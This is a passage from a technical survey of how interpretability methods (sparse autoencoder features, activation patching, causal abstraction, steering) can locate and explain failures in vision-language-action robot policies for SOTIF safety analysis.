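| Harm | The gripper injures a hand in that place | None | The entire link |

The evidence is strongest in the upper half of the table. The insufficiency remains potential until somebody shows that the policy can violate a criterion for hazardous behavior, such as a limit on contact force. Picking up butter instead of soup doesn't violate any obvious criterion of this kind.

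Grant and colleagues' experiments contribute less to the entry than their 99.6% figure suggests. They show that the expert's activations are enough to send the arm to a position regardless of the scene, but not that an ordinary failure arises in the expert. The direct route runs from the instruction tokens, which belong to the backbone, to the expert. The link between "soup" and a place on the table could be stored at either end, and blocking the route would produce the same result in both cases.

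The root cause is probably the narrow range of positions in the demonstrations. Whether this is a specification or a performance insufficiency depends on the written requirements, as with the basket that never moved.

### Perception, planning or actuation

An analyst who has to assign this failure to one of the standard's three stages can make a case for each.

The arm behaves as if the object had never moved, which could mean that perception failed. This is plausible for π0, where Zhang and colleagues found that attention from the object's name does not follow the object to its new position, and that blocking either route never made the arm reach it. In π0.5, attention does follow the object. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of attention on its new position rose from 0% to 30%. Attention is imperfect evidence that a model has located something, but together with the effect of blocking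 the image route, it makes a general failure of perception unlikely in π0.5. There are exceptions, such as the barbecue sauce, where attention barely favored the named object and the correction didn't help.

Grant and colleagues also reject a perceptual explanation, because probes can decode the instruction from the activations. But like Jiang and colleagues' probes, these show only that the policy encodes the instruction, not that it has found the object.

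π0.5's failure fits planning best, at least on the Object suite. The network has information about two destinations, and the arm usually goes to the wrong one, much as a planner might choose an outdated map entry over a fresh detection. The comparison is imperfect because π0.5 never outputs a destination and chooses its movement anew with every action chunk. Vision's influence also varies during the movement. The expert attends less to the object when the gripper is far from it, which may be why π0.5 can correct for a shift of 7 centimeters but seldom for one of 28.

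The motors carry out their commands correctly, and the correction by Zhang and colleagues more than doubled success on the Object suite without teaching the policy any new movement. The policy could evidently already grasp an object in an unfamiliar place. This weakens the case for actuation, which rests on Grant and colleagues' claim that the expert generates the motion toward fixed coordinates.

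Execution matters more in the Spatial suite. After a swap, the gripper first closed on the correct object in 90.0% of π0.5's rollouts, but the policy completed only 45.2% of the tasks. Most of these failures happened after the arm had found the right object, perhaps because it lost its grip or carried the object to the wrong place. The correction did not change how often the gripper first closed on the correct object, and it raised task completion only to 52.4%.

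## Internal features that track failure

The SOTIF entry for π0.5 leaves open where the network stores an object's remembered position. Patching a whole layer can't answer this, because the same activations also carry the instruction, the arm's posture and other information. An analyst needs a smaller unit than a layer to specify the insufficiency more precisely. One such unit could be a *feature*, a direction in the activations that ideally corresponds to a single fact, such as "the gripper is above the soup".

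### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

In OpenVLA, each token has 4,096 numbers per layer, but the network probably keeps track of more facts than that. It seems to store them in overlapping combinations, which researchers call superposition. One number then contributes to many facts, and one fact is spread over many numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It processes a token's activations h in three steps:

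1. The encoder subtracts a constant b from h and computes a score for every feature.
2. The top-k rule keeps the k highest scores and sets all the others to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by its feature's direction and adds up the results.

In formulas, with ĥ as the reconstruction:

z = TopK(W_enc·(h − b))

ĥ = W_dec·z + b

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. If five features score 0.2, 3.1, 0.4, 1.7 and 0.1, and k is 2, the reconstruction is 3.1 times the second direction plus 1.7 times the fourth, plus b. Training adjusts the matrices and b to make the error ‖h − ĥ‖² small over a large set of recorded activations. Since only k features can contribute to each reconstruction, training favors directions that stand for recurring patterns.

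Training uses no labels, so people have to work out afterwards what each feature means, usually by looking at the moments when its score is highest. They can test the interpretation by changing the scores from z to z′ while the policy runs and adding the difference to the activations:

h′ = h + W_dec·(z′ − z)

This edit preserves whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how precisely a feature might describe an insufficiency. A gripper closes short of a bowl, and an observer cannot tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. If it misjudged the position, a feature for "gripper near bowl" should be active. If that feature is inactive while one for "gripper closes next" is active, the policy decided to close too early.

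This diagnosis depends on an inactive feature being a reliable sign that the policy did not represent the named fact. Under the naming rule, at least 90% of a feature's activations must coincide with that fact, but the feature may be active in as few as 5% of the cases where the fact is true. A single inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that the representation was missing.

### Three claims about a feature and a failure

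A study can link a feature to failure in several ways, and each requires different evidence:

- The feature *predicts* failure if its activity distinguishes rollouts that will fail from those that will succeed. It may do so merely because it recognizes a difficult task.
- The feature *marks the onset* of failure if it changes when the rollout starts to go wrong. It may only register that the arm has stopped moving.
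- The feature *causes* failure if the robot would have succeeded had the feature behaved differently. Establishing this requires an intervention on the feature.

A monitor can use a feature that only predicts failure, and an engineer can use a feature that marks the onset of failure to decide which part of the rollout to examine. But a functional insufficiency in the SOTIF chain contributes to the hazardous behavior, so a feature can identify the insufficiency only if there is evidence that the feature helps cause that behavior.

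### Features that change the movement

Several studies have intervened on internal directions, mostly to change ordinary behavior rather than to explain failures. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, did this without a sparse autoencoder, because training one needs a lot of data and open robot datasets are small. They used the feedforward part of each layer, which outputs a sum of fixed vectors, weighted according to the input. Each vector raises the scores of certain words in the model's vocabulary, and these words suggest what the vector represents. The researchers selected groups of vectors for concepts such as "fast" and "slow" and held their weights at a constant value while the policy ran.

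In simulation, OpenVLA's gripper moved 27.73% farther on average with the "fast" vectors than with the "slow" ones. On a real arm controlled by π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs action tokens, the "low" and "slow" vectors had the intended effect, but "high" and "fast" hardly changed the movement. In the speed test, the arm executed only the unmodified actions while the researchers recorded what the modified policy would have done. These results show that internal directions can influence movement, but the experiments did not examine failure. Häon and colleagues also warn that a group of vectors can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", a distinction that matters to a safety analyst.

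Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) linked features more closely to failure in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. In π0.5, they found one feature that is active when the gripper is lined up above an object before a grasp, and another that is active while the arm carries the object. They strengthened each feature in three tasks. Strengthening the alignment feature made the arm hover above the object without picking it up. Strengthening the carrying feature made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, in one case pushing the basket out of the way.

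Each edit made the robot fail its task. But if π0.5 hovers over an object in an ordinary rollout, an engineer can't conclude that the alignment feature was too strong, because many other changes could also make the arm hover. Swann and colleagues also found that many features with a clear meaning had limited or unpredictable effects on the robot.

They also estimated what share of features generalize across episodes. They labeled 30 features per dataset by hand as "general" or "memorized", then trained a classifier on statistics such as the share of episodes in which a feature is active. After fine-tuning on LIBERO, 2.6% of the features in π0.5's backbone counted as general. The share was 10.8% after fine-tuning on DROID, a more varied collection of real-robot demonstrations, and 0.4% for OpenVLA on LIBERO-Goal. The memorized features respond to particular episodes or scenes, so they are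 a natural place to look for the soup's remembered position. The classifier can also label a feature as memorized because the event it responds to is rare in the data, so the difference between datasets is more informative than the absolute shares.

Ahmed and colleagues dispute that most features are memorized and attribute that finding partly to averaging all the tokens in a frame before training the autoencoder. They trained theirs on each token separately and, in π0.5, found features for 42 to 53 concepts per task that stayed precise when objects were rearranged. This is a count of concepts rather than a share of all features, so both results can be true. The π0.5 test covered only new layouts of the same tasks, whereas some OpenVLA features kept their meaning on a task absent from the autoencoder's training data.

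In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) selected features by when their activity changed. A program approximated the gripper's path with as few straight segments as possible, marked the points where the segments met as key moments, and grouped similar moments from different rollouts into events, such as a contact or a release. The researchers then ranked features by how distinctly their activity rose, fell or spiked at these events, and set the top ones to zero, one at a time. The table gives average success rates in percent.

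| Where the features were | No edit | Event-related feature off | Most active feature off | Random feature off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0 | 48.8 | 63.5 | 68.7 |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 88.3 |

In OpenVLA, features tied to events mattered more than features that were simply very active. In π0.5's action expert, removing either kind stopped the robot from completing its tasks, so whether a feature was tied to an event didn't indicate how important it was. In both OpenVLA and the action expert, event-related features mattered about as much for other tasks as for the tasks they came from. Jin and colleagues conclude that the action expert is broadly sensitive to removing features, not that each feature controls one event.

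Smaller edits can change the movement without causing failure. Multiplying one feature in the action expert by 1.5 made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 centimeters higher on average, and all 30 trials succeeded. This feature came from the random comparison group, so a feature can affect how the robot moves without standing out at events.

The experiments establish that success depends on some of these features but, as with attention knockout, not that the features cause ordinary failures.

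### Predicting failure before the point of no return

Other researchers start from rollouts that fail without any intervention and try to predict the outcome from the activations. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) describes two earlier detectors of this kind. SAFE learns to detect failures across many tasks from a VLA model's activations. Mahato and Ren showed that a linear classifier can detect an approaching failure from OpenVLA's activations when the images differ from those in training. Both studies measured how long before the end of the rollout the warning came. But a robot may keep moving long after it can no longer succeed, so a warning can come well before the end and still be too late to save the task.

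Rogers and colleagues therefore measured warnings against a *point of no return*. They ran OpenVLA 50 times on each of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks. Of the 500 rollouts, 51.6% succeeded, and the rest timed out after 520 steps. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features and k = 64 on the network's first-layer activations, averaged over the image tokens. For each time step, they fitted a logistic regression to estimate the probability of failure from the features' average activity over the last 40 steps. They held out 95 rollouts for testing, 51 of which failed.

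To find out whether a failing robot could still have recovered, they returned the simulator to a saved state and let the policy continue four times. OpenVLA normally picks the most probable action, which would have reproduced the original failure, so they sampled actions at random from its probabilities instead. The estimated recoverability at step t is

R(t) = (number of continuations that succeed) / 4

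The point of no return is the earliest tested step after which every estimate is at most 0.1. With four continuations, an estimate that low means that none succeeded.

They report the quality of the predictions as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure receives a higher score than a randomly chosen success:

AUROC = Pr[score(failure) > score(success)]

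An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every failure scores higher than every success. The AUROC does not depend on the alarm threshold.

Over all frames of the test rollouts, including those in which failure was already unavoidable, the features reached an AUROC of 0.81 and the raw activations 0.80. Before the point of no return, the features reached 0.71 and the raw activations 0.65. With only 25 failures, the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely (0.62 to 0.79 and 0.57 to 0.74), so the features may not be better predictors than the raw activations. But both intervals lie above 0.5 (chance level), which is good evidence that OpenVLA's activations contain some information that predicts failure while the robot can still recover.

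Whether such a warning is useful depends on the threshold. In the next table, an alarm is useful if it comes before the point of no return, and the warning time is the median number of steps from the alarm to that point.

| Alarm threshold | Failures with a useful alarm | Successes with a false alarm | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 64% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 55% | 25% | 160 steps |
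| 0.9 | 33% | 14% | 70 steps |

A threshold of 0.5 would interrupt almost two thirds of the rollouts that were going to succeed, while a threshold of 0.9 would miss two thirds of the failures. For a more reliable robot, a larger share of the alarms would be false. If a policy failed in 5% of rollouts and the same rates applied, a threshold of 0.9 would produce about 17 useful alarms and 133 false ones in 1,000 rollouts.

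The point of no return is a rough estimate. One success in four continuations is compatible with a true success rate from 5% to 70%. Continuations that start late in a rollout can fail only because time runs out, so Rogers and colleagues excluded points of no return after step 420. Random sampling also changes the policy's behavior. In one rollout, the arm was stuck against the roof of a microwave from about step 207, but sampled actions occasionally shook it free, which made the estimated point of no return too late. The estimate also applies only to this policy, and a human operator might still have completed the task after that point.

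### Markers of a failure that has begun

For each feature, Rogers and colleagues then took the 30 rollouts in which it was most active and counted the successes. Only one of feature 480's 30 rollouts succeeded, and they came from four different tasks. The feature's activity typically rises sharply and stays high while the arm is nearly motionless next to its target, such as the handle of a moka pot. The feature therefore appears to mark a stalled grasp.

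Features 850, 35 and 467 also had one success in 30, but all of their top rollouts came from a single task, putting two moka pots on a stove. OpenVLA completed this task in only 12% of attempts, so a feature that only detected the task would have a success rate almost as low. Rogers and colleagues describe their features as markers of an outcome rather than its causes. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) also classifies features by whether they are associated with success or with a failure that it attributes to "state hallucination". These associations can help predict outcomes, but they do not by themselves show that the features cause them.

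Ahmed and colleagues defined the onset of failure as the last time the robot drops the object or, if earlier, the step by which 90% of successful rollouts had reached a stage that the failed one never reaches. Their monitor, MIND, tracks which named features are active, for how long, and how often they switch on and off. In simulated tests of π0.5, it detected 99% of failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful rollouts. A monitor using all the activations detected 95%, with 6% false alarms. MIND's alarm typically came 10 steps after the onset, and the other monitor's came 25 steps after it. A rule that only checked whether a rollout was taking unusually long raised an alarm 49 to 158 steps after the onset.

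MIND's AUROC on π0.5 was 0.991, far above the 0.71 that Rogers and colleagues found for OpenVLA before the point of no return. The policies and tasks differ, but much of the gap probably comes from timing, since it is easier to recognize a failure that has begun than to predict one. Ahmed and colleagues scored only the opening frames of each LingBot-VLA rollout, and the AUROC was 0.72 for pressing a bell and 0.58 for lifting a pot, where most failures happened later.

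Recognizing a failure is also easier than identifying its type. A language model that wrote short diagnoses from MIND's record of features named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. The researchers attribute this to a list of concepts that did not cover all the phases needed to tell the failures apart. On a physical robot running π0.5, the monitor's AUROC was 0.70 for one task and 0.60 for another, and the confidence intervals included chance. The operator had cut off failing attempts after about two seconds, so the recordings contained little of the failure.

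Some of the named features influence the arm's movement. In OpenVLA, Ahmed and colleagues held one feature at a time at a high value and measured how often the arm moved in the direction the feature was named for. For 12 of 14 motions, the share of steps with that movement rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. In π0.5, however, holding the feature for movement along +x at a high value reduced that movement from 36% of steps to 6%. The wrist in the MolmoBot experiment also turned opposite to the intended direction. In both cases the feature influences the movement, but an engineer can't predict from its name which way an edit will move the robot.

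These edits did not test whether the features that raised an alarm had caused the failure. An experimenter could test this for feature 480 by returning the simulator to a state just before the feature rises, holding the feature at a level typical of successful rollouts, and counting how many continuations succeed. A random edit of the same size would serve as a control. Rogers and colleagues already had the saved states and the continuations, but they did not edit the features.

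### Accurate reconstructions and misleading descriptions

Such an experiment also depends on whether the autoencoder preserves the information the policy uses, and reconstruction accuracy is a poor guide to this. Jin and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations with their reconstructions, one layer at a time. The reconstruction captured 91.1% of the variation in the first layer and 99.9% in a middle layer, but in both cases the success rate fell from 68.0% to zero. OpenVLA chooses each of the seven numbers in an action from 256 possible values, so a small error can select the wrong value, and these errors accumulate over the rollout. π0.5, which outputs continuous actions, still succeeded in more than 95% of rollouts at every layer tested.

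Grant and colleagues found that π0.5 is also sensitive to losing the differences between its action tokens, which its action expert processes 50 at a time. The researchers compared an autoencoder that reconstructs each token separately with one that reconstructs only their average. The policy succeeded in 89.9% of rollouts normally, 81.3% with separate reconstructions, and 3.3% with the average, even though the reconstruction appeared to capture more than 95% of the variation. Averaging removes the differences between tokens that distinguish approaching an object from finishing the task, so an autoencoder can reproduce the average accurately without containing any of this information.

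Averaging does not harm every policy. SmolVLA did equally well with the average and with separate reconstructions, and X-VLA succeeded more often with the average (80.4% versus 50.6%). Averaging also did no such damage in X-VLA, GR00T N1.5 or OpenVLA-OFT when the experimenters preserved the part of the activations that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. An analyst therefore has to test each autoencoder by running the robot with it. A detector that only reads the features cannot disrupt the policy this way, but averaging may still discard information the detector needs, such as an object's position in the image.

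A negative result can also mislead. Grant and colleagues switched off features associated with concepts such as objects and motions, one at a time. This had no effect on success in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task, depending on the model. The policy may still use the concept in these cases, because other features can carry the same information.

Feature descriptions also need testing. Rogers and colleagues had a vision-language model describe the moments when a feature's activity rises. A second model, given only this description, predicted how active the feature would be in new video clips. Across 12 combinations of feature and task, the average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when the researchers swapped in descriptions of other features.

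One description scored lower than a replacement taken from another feature. It associated feature 850 with an open gripper approaching a moka pot and scored 0.42, while the replacement scored 0.95 on the same clips. The description of feature 132, placing a book in a caddy, scored 0.97, but its replacement scored 0.92, so the description was accurate without being specific to that feature. Rogers and colleagues treat individual descriptions as hypotheses. An analyst who copied feature 850's description into a SOTIF entry would probably send the engineers looking for the wrong behavior.

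## When a located part counts as the cause

Suppose an engineer blocks one route inside a policy, and the arm stops reaching for the soup's old position. The engineer might reason as follows:

1. Changing part P changes the hazardous behavior.
2. Therefore, the insufficiency lies in P.
3. Therefore, repairing P will remove the hazardous behavior.

The observation in step 1 can mislead if the change pushes the network into a state that no camera image would produce. Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1, since a robot relies on many parts that have nothing wrong with them. Step 3 fails if another part produces the same behavior after the repair. Step 1 can also miss a faulty P, because changing P alone may have no effect even when P is at fault.

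### But-for causes and two sufficient routes

The usual legal test is that A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, states this test for a model made of variables and equations. X = x is a *but-for cause* of an outcome φ if both occurred and some other value x′ would have prevented the outcome:

[X ← x′] not φ

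In one of Halpern's examples, lightning strikes a dry forest and an arsonist drops a match. Each is a but-for cause if the fire needed both, but neither is if either alone was enough, because the forest would have burned anyway.

A policy can have the same structure. Suppose the word "soup" sends the arm to the old position by a direct route from the instruction, and the arm's starting posture triggers the same memorized reach. If an engineer blocks only the instruction route or hides only the joint state, the arm still goes to the old position. Testing one route at a time would identify neither as the cause, just as CanTest finds no decisive error when a navigation agent makes two mistakes that are each enough to cause failure.

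Halpern and Judea Pearl developed the concept of an *actual cause* for such cases. Their earlier versions apply the but-for test in an imagined situation where other variables may take different values. With the posture route switched off, the instruction route makes the difference, so it counts as a cause, and so does the posture route by the same reasoning. Halpern's modified definition is stricter. X = x is an actual cause of φ if:

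- X = x and φ both occurred;
- for some x′ and some set W of other variables, held at the values w that they actually had, [X ← x′, W ← w] not φ;
- no smaller part of X meets these conditions.

The posture route was active in the failed rollout, so the failure still occurs when that route is held at its actual value. Under this definition, only the two routes together count as a cause, and each is part of it. This matches the engineer's need to repair both. If the failure had needed both routes, repairing either would have been enough. In ISO's vocabulary, two routes that are each sufficient for the failure resemble two single-point insufficiencies, while two routes that are both necessary resemble multiple-point insufficiencies.

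The second route may instead be a backup that works only when the first is inactive. In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Billy's would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so her throw fails the but-for test. But Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw is the cause. An experimenter can do the same with a network by blocking the first route while keeping the suspected backup at the activations recorded in the original run. If the reach now stops, the first route was a cause, even though an ordinary knockout would not have shown it.

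*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses these two patterns, overdetermination and preemption, as its synthetic test cases. Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about how to define a cause. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) objects that in one voting example, the modified version makes every vote a cause if parts of causes count as causes. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove any definition right and aims only to show that his is useful. A safety analyst can avoid much of the dispute by recording which parts the experimenter changed and which stayed fixed.

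Actual causation also concerns a single event. Halpern contrasts "smoking causes lung cancer" with the claim that David's smoking caused his cancer last year. A SOTIF entry is a general claim, so an experiment on one rollout has to be repeated across scenes before it supports the entry.

### When "see, choose, move" is a correct summary

The two-route example assumes that the engineer already knows what each route carries. *Causal abstraction* is a theory of when such a description of a network is correct. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, start with a simple high-level model and assign a separate group of the network's activations to each of its variables. A translation τ converts the activations into values of those variables. The simple model is a correct abstraction if, for every intervention i on the network that has a counterpart ω(i) in the model,

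τ(network after i) = model after ω(i)

Analysts test this with *interchange interventions*. They patch one group of activations from a run on a source input into a run on a base input, then check whether the output matches the simple model's prediction for the same swap.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that takes two pairs of shapes and outputs "true" when both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two answers. For the base input triangle, triangle, triangle, square, only the first pair matches, so the output is "false". The experimenter then takes a source input whose first pair doesn't match and copies the values of the four neurons assigned to the first comparison into the base run. Now neither pair counts as matching, and the output changes to "true", as it should. The researchers built this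 network by hand to implement the algorithm, and it passes every such test on all 81 inputs.

For a robot, "see" could stand for the objects' positions, "choose" for the named object, and "move" for a reach to the chosen object's position. Suppose the base input shows milk on the left and soup on the right, with the instruction to pick up the milk. The model makes these predictions:

| Activations replaced | Source input | Predicted reach |
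|---|---|---|
| None | – | Left |
| "Choose" | Instruction names the soup | Right |
| "See" | Milk and soup have traded places | Right |
| Both | Both changes | Left |

The test in the last row is the strictest, because an edit that only pushes the arm to the right would pass the two tests before it.

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports edits of this kind in MolmoAct2, an open VLA model. The experimenters replaced activations at an early token for the object's noun, at image tokens in a middle layer, or at a late token from which the model reads out its action. Each replacement turned the predicted reach toward the other object, with the images and instruction unchanged. In 60 closed-loop trials, editing about two features at the noun token made the policy reach for the other object every time and put it in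 the basket in 93.3% of trials. The objects' positions varied between trials, so the edit must have changed which object the policy targeted and not just a direction of movement. This is good evidence for something like "choose" in MolmoAct2. The experimenters edited one site at a time, so the test in the last row remains open.

Few trained networks will pass every test, so Geiger and colleagues also use *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of swaps for which the network and the simple model give the same output. The score depends on the scenes tested. In π0.5, a remembered position often outweighs the visible one, so the simple model "see, choose, move" could score well with objects in their usual places and badly after somebody rearranges them. A safety case therefore needs the score from the rearranged scenes.

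The score also depends on how freely the analyst may choose the translation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, an arbitrarily powerful translation can match any network to any algorithm. A high score with such a translation is therefore not evidence that the network implements the algorithm. Most researchers use only linear translations, but this assumes that the network encodes information linearly.

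Learned translations can exaggerate effects even when they are linear. Distributed alignment search trains a direction in the activations so that swapping it changes the output as intended. In one example from *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), swapping a learned direction just before the output of a small language model moved the answer three times as far as swapping the entire state. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so if the whole moves the answer by 1 unit and the learned direction moves it by 3, the rest must move it back by about 2. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of swapping the whole state instead of rewarding ever larger effects. An analyst should therefore report the effect of swapping the whole state alongside that of any learned part.

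### Necessary parts and defective parts

Cutting a policy off from its camera images may stop it from knocking over a glass because the policy no longer does anything useful. Similarly, cutting the power stops a lamp from flickering, even though the power supply may be fine.

Halpern addresses this by requiring the comparison situation to be at least as normal as what actually happened. A lamp without power is less normal than a lamp with it. In a SOTIF analysis, the written requirements can supply the norm. A part is a candidate for the insufficiency only if some change to it lets the robot meet the requirement, which includes doing the task. Zhang and colleagues' correction of π0.5 made the arm reach moved objects more often, so it comes closer to meeting this condition than a knockout that leaves the arm idle.

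### States the network never reaches

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural distribution. The shift can be harmless, but it can also activate hidden circuits that play no role in normal operation.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) showed how patching can mislead, using a network with three hidden units. The first follows the input, but the output ignores it. The second can affect the output, but it stays at zero for every input. The third follows the input and determines the output. Suppose an experimenter runs the network on an input of 0 and patches in values from a run on an input of 1, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. This adds ½ to each of them. If the second unit has a weight of 2 in the output, the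 output rises by 1, exactly as if the experimenter had patched the third unit. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that the first two units normally determine the output.

One check is to remove the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and patch only the rest. Another is to measure how much the remaining part varies in ordinary runs, which would show here that the second unit never varies. Researchers have disputed how often the problem occurs in practice. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) addresses the lack of evidence by constructing cases where the true mechanism is known and scoring detectors against them.

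For a robot, the experimenter can also take replacement activations from real rollouts that resemble the failed one. The resulting state may still be unnatural, because the patched layer's activations may be inconsistent with those in the unpatched layers around it.

### Compensation by other parts

In 2023, *The Hydra Effect* reported that removing one attention layer of a language model causes another layer to compensate. A knockout can therefore make an important part look unimportant.

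Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts were already at work before the removal. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these core neurons by a dose λ, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. They then measured how much another component r contributed to the correct verdict:

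E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r·λ

If γ_r is negative, the component is a counterweight that works against the core neurons. Weakening the core neurons also weakens this opposition, which looks like compensation even though nothing new has become active. Of 81 components downstream of the core neurons, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at doses in between. The researchers selected the components for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold elsewhere, and robot policies may behave differently.

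A counterweight affects the outcome even when nobody intervenes, unlike a backup such as Billy's rock. The same experiment helps with both. Removing the suspect part while holding later components at their recorded activations keeps a backup from starting and a counterweight from weakening. Comparing the result with an ordinary knockout shows how much the rest of the network compensated.

### The comparison input

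The dose also explains why different ways of removing a part give different answers. Setting a neuron to zero, to its average, or to its value on another input corresponds to different doses. Geiger and colleagues give a simpler example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird pecks at anything red. The target's crimson color made the bird peck if the comparison is with a blue target, but not if it is with a scarlet one, because the bird would have pecked at that too.

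Suppose a robot arm hits a glass in dim light. Patching in activations from a scene without the glass shows which parts of the policy respond to the glass, while using activations from the same scene in bright light shows which parts respond to the lighting. Both results can be correct, so a report that "layer 7 matters" is incomplete without the comparison scene.

The but-for test requires only that some alternative value prevent the outcome, so an engineer who tries enough values may find one that does so even in an irrelevant part. Choosing the comparison in advance helps prevent this. A reasonable choice is the most similar scene in which the robot meets the requirement.

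### Early errors in a closed loop

Halpern's models don't allow feedback, but a robot's actions change its next camera image. The usual solution is to give each time step its own variables, so that the gripper's position at step 10 affects the image at step 11 but nothing earlier.

This makes the model consistent but leaves many causes to choose from. Suppose the arm drifts one centimeter at step 10 and knocks over a can at step 60. Correcting the action at either step 10 or step 50 prevents the accident. If the robot is required to recover from a one-centimeter drift, its failure to do so is a separate insufficiency from the drift.

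An experimenter can test whether an edit at step 10 affects later actions through the changed scene by running the policy twice with the edit. In one run, the robot moves freely. In the other, the policy receives the images and joint states recorded in the original rollout, regardless of its actions. Since π0.5 receives no earlier images, an effect that appears only in the free run must have passed through the scene.

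### Where to edit

Finding a part does not necessarily show where to make a repair. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examined causal tracing, a form of activation patching that researchers had used to find where language models store facts. The choice of layer affected how well an edit replaced a fact, but the tracing results did not predict which layer was best to edit.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether a successful edit shows where a behavior is located. An earlier method had used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B, a language model, as the location of truthfulness. Using that method's simple edits, editing the selected heads made the model's answers much more truthful than editing random heads did, which seemed to be strong evidence for the location. Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible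 edit for each set of heads. Random sets of 16 now often worked as well as the selected ones, and both came close to the effect of training the whole model. They also tried 24 single heads, and five were as effective as training the whole model, although none had high probe accuracy.

A sufficiently good edit at any of many locations in a model can apparently produce truthful answers. An engineer who repairs a robot by training one layer has therefore shown that changing the layer can correct the behavior, but not that the insufficiency was in that layer. Wang and Veitch's result casts less doubt on evidence from a small, fixed edit than on evidence from a trained one, because training can build a new solution at almost any location.

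### Repair as a test

Repair is still the strongest test available, because it checks the claim that matters most to the engineer. After the engineer changes the part or the training data, the failure should disappear in new rollouts. Related failures should disappear too. If the insufficiency is a remembered position, for example, a repair that helps with soup should also help with ketchup. Nothing else should get worse, including contact forces and near misses, which a success rate doesn't measure. If the claim is about location, an equally large change elsewhere should work less well.

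Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, report one of the larger improvements from changing a robot policy's activations. For each task, they recorded activations in the action expert during 15 rollouts, then built one filter from the successes and one from the failures. A filter multiplies each independent direction of variation by

μ = v / (v + 1/α²)

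where v is how much the activations vary in that direction and α sets how much the filter lets through. Directions with a lot of variation pass almost unchanged, and the others shrink. COAST combines the two filters into a matrix C that keeps directions prominent in successes but not in failures. While the robot works, it replaces the activations h at one layer with

h′ = (1 − β)·h + β·C·h

A small β, usually 0.1 or 0.3, worked best. With the best version of the method for each benchmark, π0.5's success rate rose from 43% to 80% on LIBERO-10, from 57% to 82% on 26 MetaWorld tasks, and from 40% to 56% on RoboCasa, which simulates varied kitchens. On three tasks with a real robot, it rose by an average of about 40 percentage points. For LIBERO and MetaWorld, Miao and colleagues used policies from early in training because fully trained ones failed too rarely, so the gains on those two benchmarks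 may partly reflect weaknesses that more training would have removed.

The researchers also tested a filter of the same strength that used random directions. The table gives success rates in percent for π0.5 on MetaWorld. Each entry is based on 15 rollouts, and the results for each filter use the best of several settings.

| Task | No filter | COAST | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | 33 | 87 | 80 |
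| Push with a stick | 20 | 80 | 73 |
| Assembly | 27 | 100 | 60 |
| Pull a lever | 27 | 60 | 40 |
| Average of 26 tasks | 58 | 80 | 55 |

On average, random directions did not help, so COAST's directions contain information about success. But on the hammer task, a random filter was almost as good as COAST's. An engineer who tested only that task, without a random control, might have concluded that COAST's filter had found the cause of the failures.

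The evidence on location is weaker. Miao and colleagues hypothesize that the action expert is the bottleneck because it fails to use information the backbone encodes. The gains fit this explanation, but a filter in the expert could also compensate for a weak signal from the backbone. In a diffusion policy, COAST helped at almost every layer they tried, which does not suggest that the problem is in any particular layer.

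The paper also applied filters fitted on one task to other tasks, which is the right kind of test for related failures. Filters transferred better between tasks whose failures had similar activations. However, some reported gains don't fit the main results. One is a gain of 67 percentage points on a LIBERO task that π0.5 already completed in 80% of rollouts. The transfer results must use a different baseline or contain an error, so they are hard to count as evidence.

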